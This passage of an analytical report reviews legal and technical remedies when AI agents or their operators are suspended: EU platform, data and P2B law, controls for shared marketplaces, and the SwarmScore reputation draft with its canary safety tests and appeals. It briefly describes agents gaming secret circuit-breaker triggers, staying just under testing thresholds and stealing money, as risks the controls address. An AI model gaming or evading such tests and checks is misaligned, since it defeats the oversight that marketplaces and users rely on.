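| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions with serious effects | Individuals | Only if the operator is an individual |
| Platform-to-business regulation | Reasons, notice before termination, a complaint system and mediation | Businesses in the EU that sell to consumers there through a platform | Only if the agent sells to consumers |

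The Digital Services Act covers restrictions on content that is illegal or breaks a service's terms. If ClawHub hides a publisher's skill, the publisher has a good case for being given reasons under Article 17. Article 20 might not help, because it exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue. The Act's coverage is less clear when a model provider closes an API account, since the provider processes what customers send but doesn't publish it. It is also doubtful that the Act covers Google's Antigravity suspensions, because Google objected to the tool that users connected with and not to any content.

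The Hansons should be able to rely on Article 20, since they live in the EU and Facebook and Instagram are online platforms. If software alone rejected their appeal, Meta broke the rule. The Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, though the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

Article 23 resembles the milder penalty for false reporters. Before stopping someone's reports, the platform has to consider how many were baseless, what share of the total that was, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the reporter intended. A rival who files four reports from four new accounts would probably escape this penalty, because each account has sent only one.

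Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may make a solely automated decision that significantly affects someone only if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. A sole trader could invoke these rights after losing an account, but a company couldn't. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a service that scores an individual's agent if marketplaces rely heavily on the score.

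The platform-to-business regulation, listed as in force in the EU's EUR-Lex database, fits marketplace suspensions best. Platforms must set out their grounds for suspension in their terms and give reasons by the time a suspension takes effect. Before ending the relationship altogether, they must give 30 days' notice with reasons, with exceptions for repeat offenders, according to Eubelius' *More protection for undertakings that offer goods and services through online platforms*. A platform may keep the penalty in place while it considers a complaint. Small platforms don't have to run a complaint system, and the regulation doesn't oblige member states to impose fines.

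An operator in France would qualify if its agent sells translations to French consumers through a marketplace, but not if the agent sells only to other companies' agents, because the regulation defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade. The owner of a shopping agent would not qualify either, because the owner is buying rather than selling. The regulation does not cover a payment service that blocks an agent, or an open registry such as the Ethereum one if no company has a contract with the sellers.

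An agent service may also fall outside the P2B Regulation's definition of a platform. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reads the definition as requiring the platform to have a contract with both sides of the sale, although the wording mentions only the contract with the business. A shopping agent can buy from a shop's website without a contract between the agent's provider and the shop. On that reading, if the provider's software stops visiting the shop, the shop can't demand reasons under the regulation.

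The regulation may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of it, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made much of it redundant (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many digital laws. Member governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The redundancy argument is only partly right, because Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act have no equivalent to the 30 days' notice, and the regulation also covers suspensions unrelated to content.

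The same package could change Article 22. In June 2026, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the proposed safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### Controls for marketplaces with shared rules

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, commissioned by Australia's industry department, sorts controls by who can impose them. A marketplace where several organisations share common rules can name arbitrators in advance, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel high-value deals. Reid and colleagues note that this remedy works only at human speed.

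Cancellation periods reduce B. If customers can undo most of an offender's damage, B might fall from $9,000 to $1,000, which raises the threshold for suspension from 10% to 50%. The platform can then wait for better evidence. Limits on how fast an agent acts and how much it spends also reduce B, and nobody has to accuse the agent of anything. The drawback is that honest customers also wait, which matters most for agents that deliver in seconds.

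To limit overuse of a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that first slow agents down and then pause the whole system. They want the trigger conditions kept secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy is easy to defend for a pause of a few minutes, but it prevents owners from properly contesting a long suspension.

In one example, a marketplace automatically suspends sales agents whose prices rise together, to guard against collusion. But prices also rise together when a common supplier charges more, so a marketplace that acted on the pattern alone could suspend all its honest sellers on the same day.

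Fewer of these controls are available on the open internet, where nobody can compel agents to join. Reid and colleagues conclude that reputation systems there need protection against fake identities. They also conclude that these systems need incentives for negative reports, because AI-written summaries give praise too much weight. They report that no deployed system meets either requirement. They analyse controls but don't measure how well they work, so their framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence for any control.

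### SwarmScore

*SwarmScore-Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes a reputation score for agents with explicit rules for errors and appeals. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and expires on March 8, 2027, unless Stone renews it.

The score runs from 0 to 1,000, and 100 of the points measure safety. The marketplace calculates these points by sending an agent requests designed to provoke misbehaviour, called canary tests, in sessions separate from its paid work. Testing becomes compulsory once an operator's agents together reach 25 payments or 50 sessions in 90 days, or handle one deal of at least $5,000. Counting by operator prevents operators from avoiding the tests by splitting work among many agents, if the marketplace knows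 who the operator is.

Pattern-matching software grades the clear answers. At least three AI models, whose names the marketplace keeps secret, vote on the rest. An unclear answer earns half marks, so agents can't avoid failing by being vague. However, an honest agent that asks what the user means could also lose points.

Stone states in advance which results would force a review:

| Check | Level that triggers a review |
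|---|---|
| False positives in the pattern software, checked by hand each month on ten agents | More than 5% |
| Agents that appear to stay just under the testing threshold | More than 10% |
| Operators who leave in the first 30 days | More than 15% |
| Share of the variation in real incidents that safety scores explain, after 90 days | Less than 30% |

The last check is the most valuable because it tests whether a low score predicts harm. The first check would often miss grading errors. If reviewers check one answer a month from each of ten agents and 5% of the grades are wrong, they will find no errors in about 60% of months (0.95^10). If 10% are wrong, they will still find none in about 35% of months. Checking 100 answers a month would be far more reliable.

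An operator can dispute a result within seven days, and a human expert should decide within 24 hours. The first appeal each quarter is free and later ones cost $50, a fee that discourages spam but would exceed what many small agents earn. While an appeal is pending, the marketplace leaves the disputed test out of the score and marks the score as under review. Agents that score below 60 on safety get general feedback and 30 days to improve before the marketplace makes them less visible. Public penalties need written notice and a decision by three people. These terms are generous to an agent that gave a poor answer in a test, but 30 days would be far too long to leave an agent that is stealing money fully visible.

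Stone reports no trial results. The main design choices came out of a debate among six AI agents, and the draft requires further testing before launch. Its worked example contains an arithmetic error. An agent passes 7 of 8 serious tests and half-passes the other, passes 2 of 3 medium tests, and passes the only minor test. The draft weights these tests at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, so the agent earns 9.0 of a possible 10.1 points, or 89 out of 100. The draft instead divides the 9.0 points by 12, the number of tests, and gets 75. The top tier requires at least 80, so a marketplace that copied the example would wrongly exclude the agent from that tier. The agent's owner could prove the mistake only because Stone published the formula.
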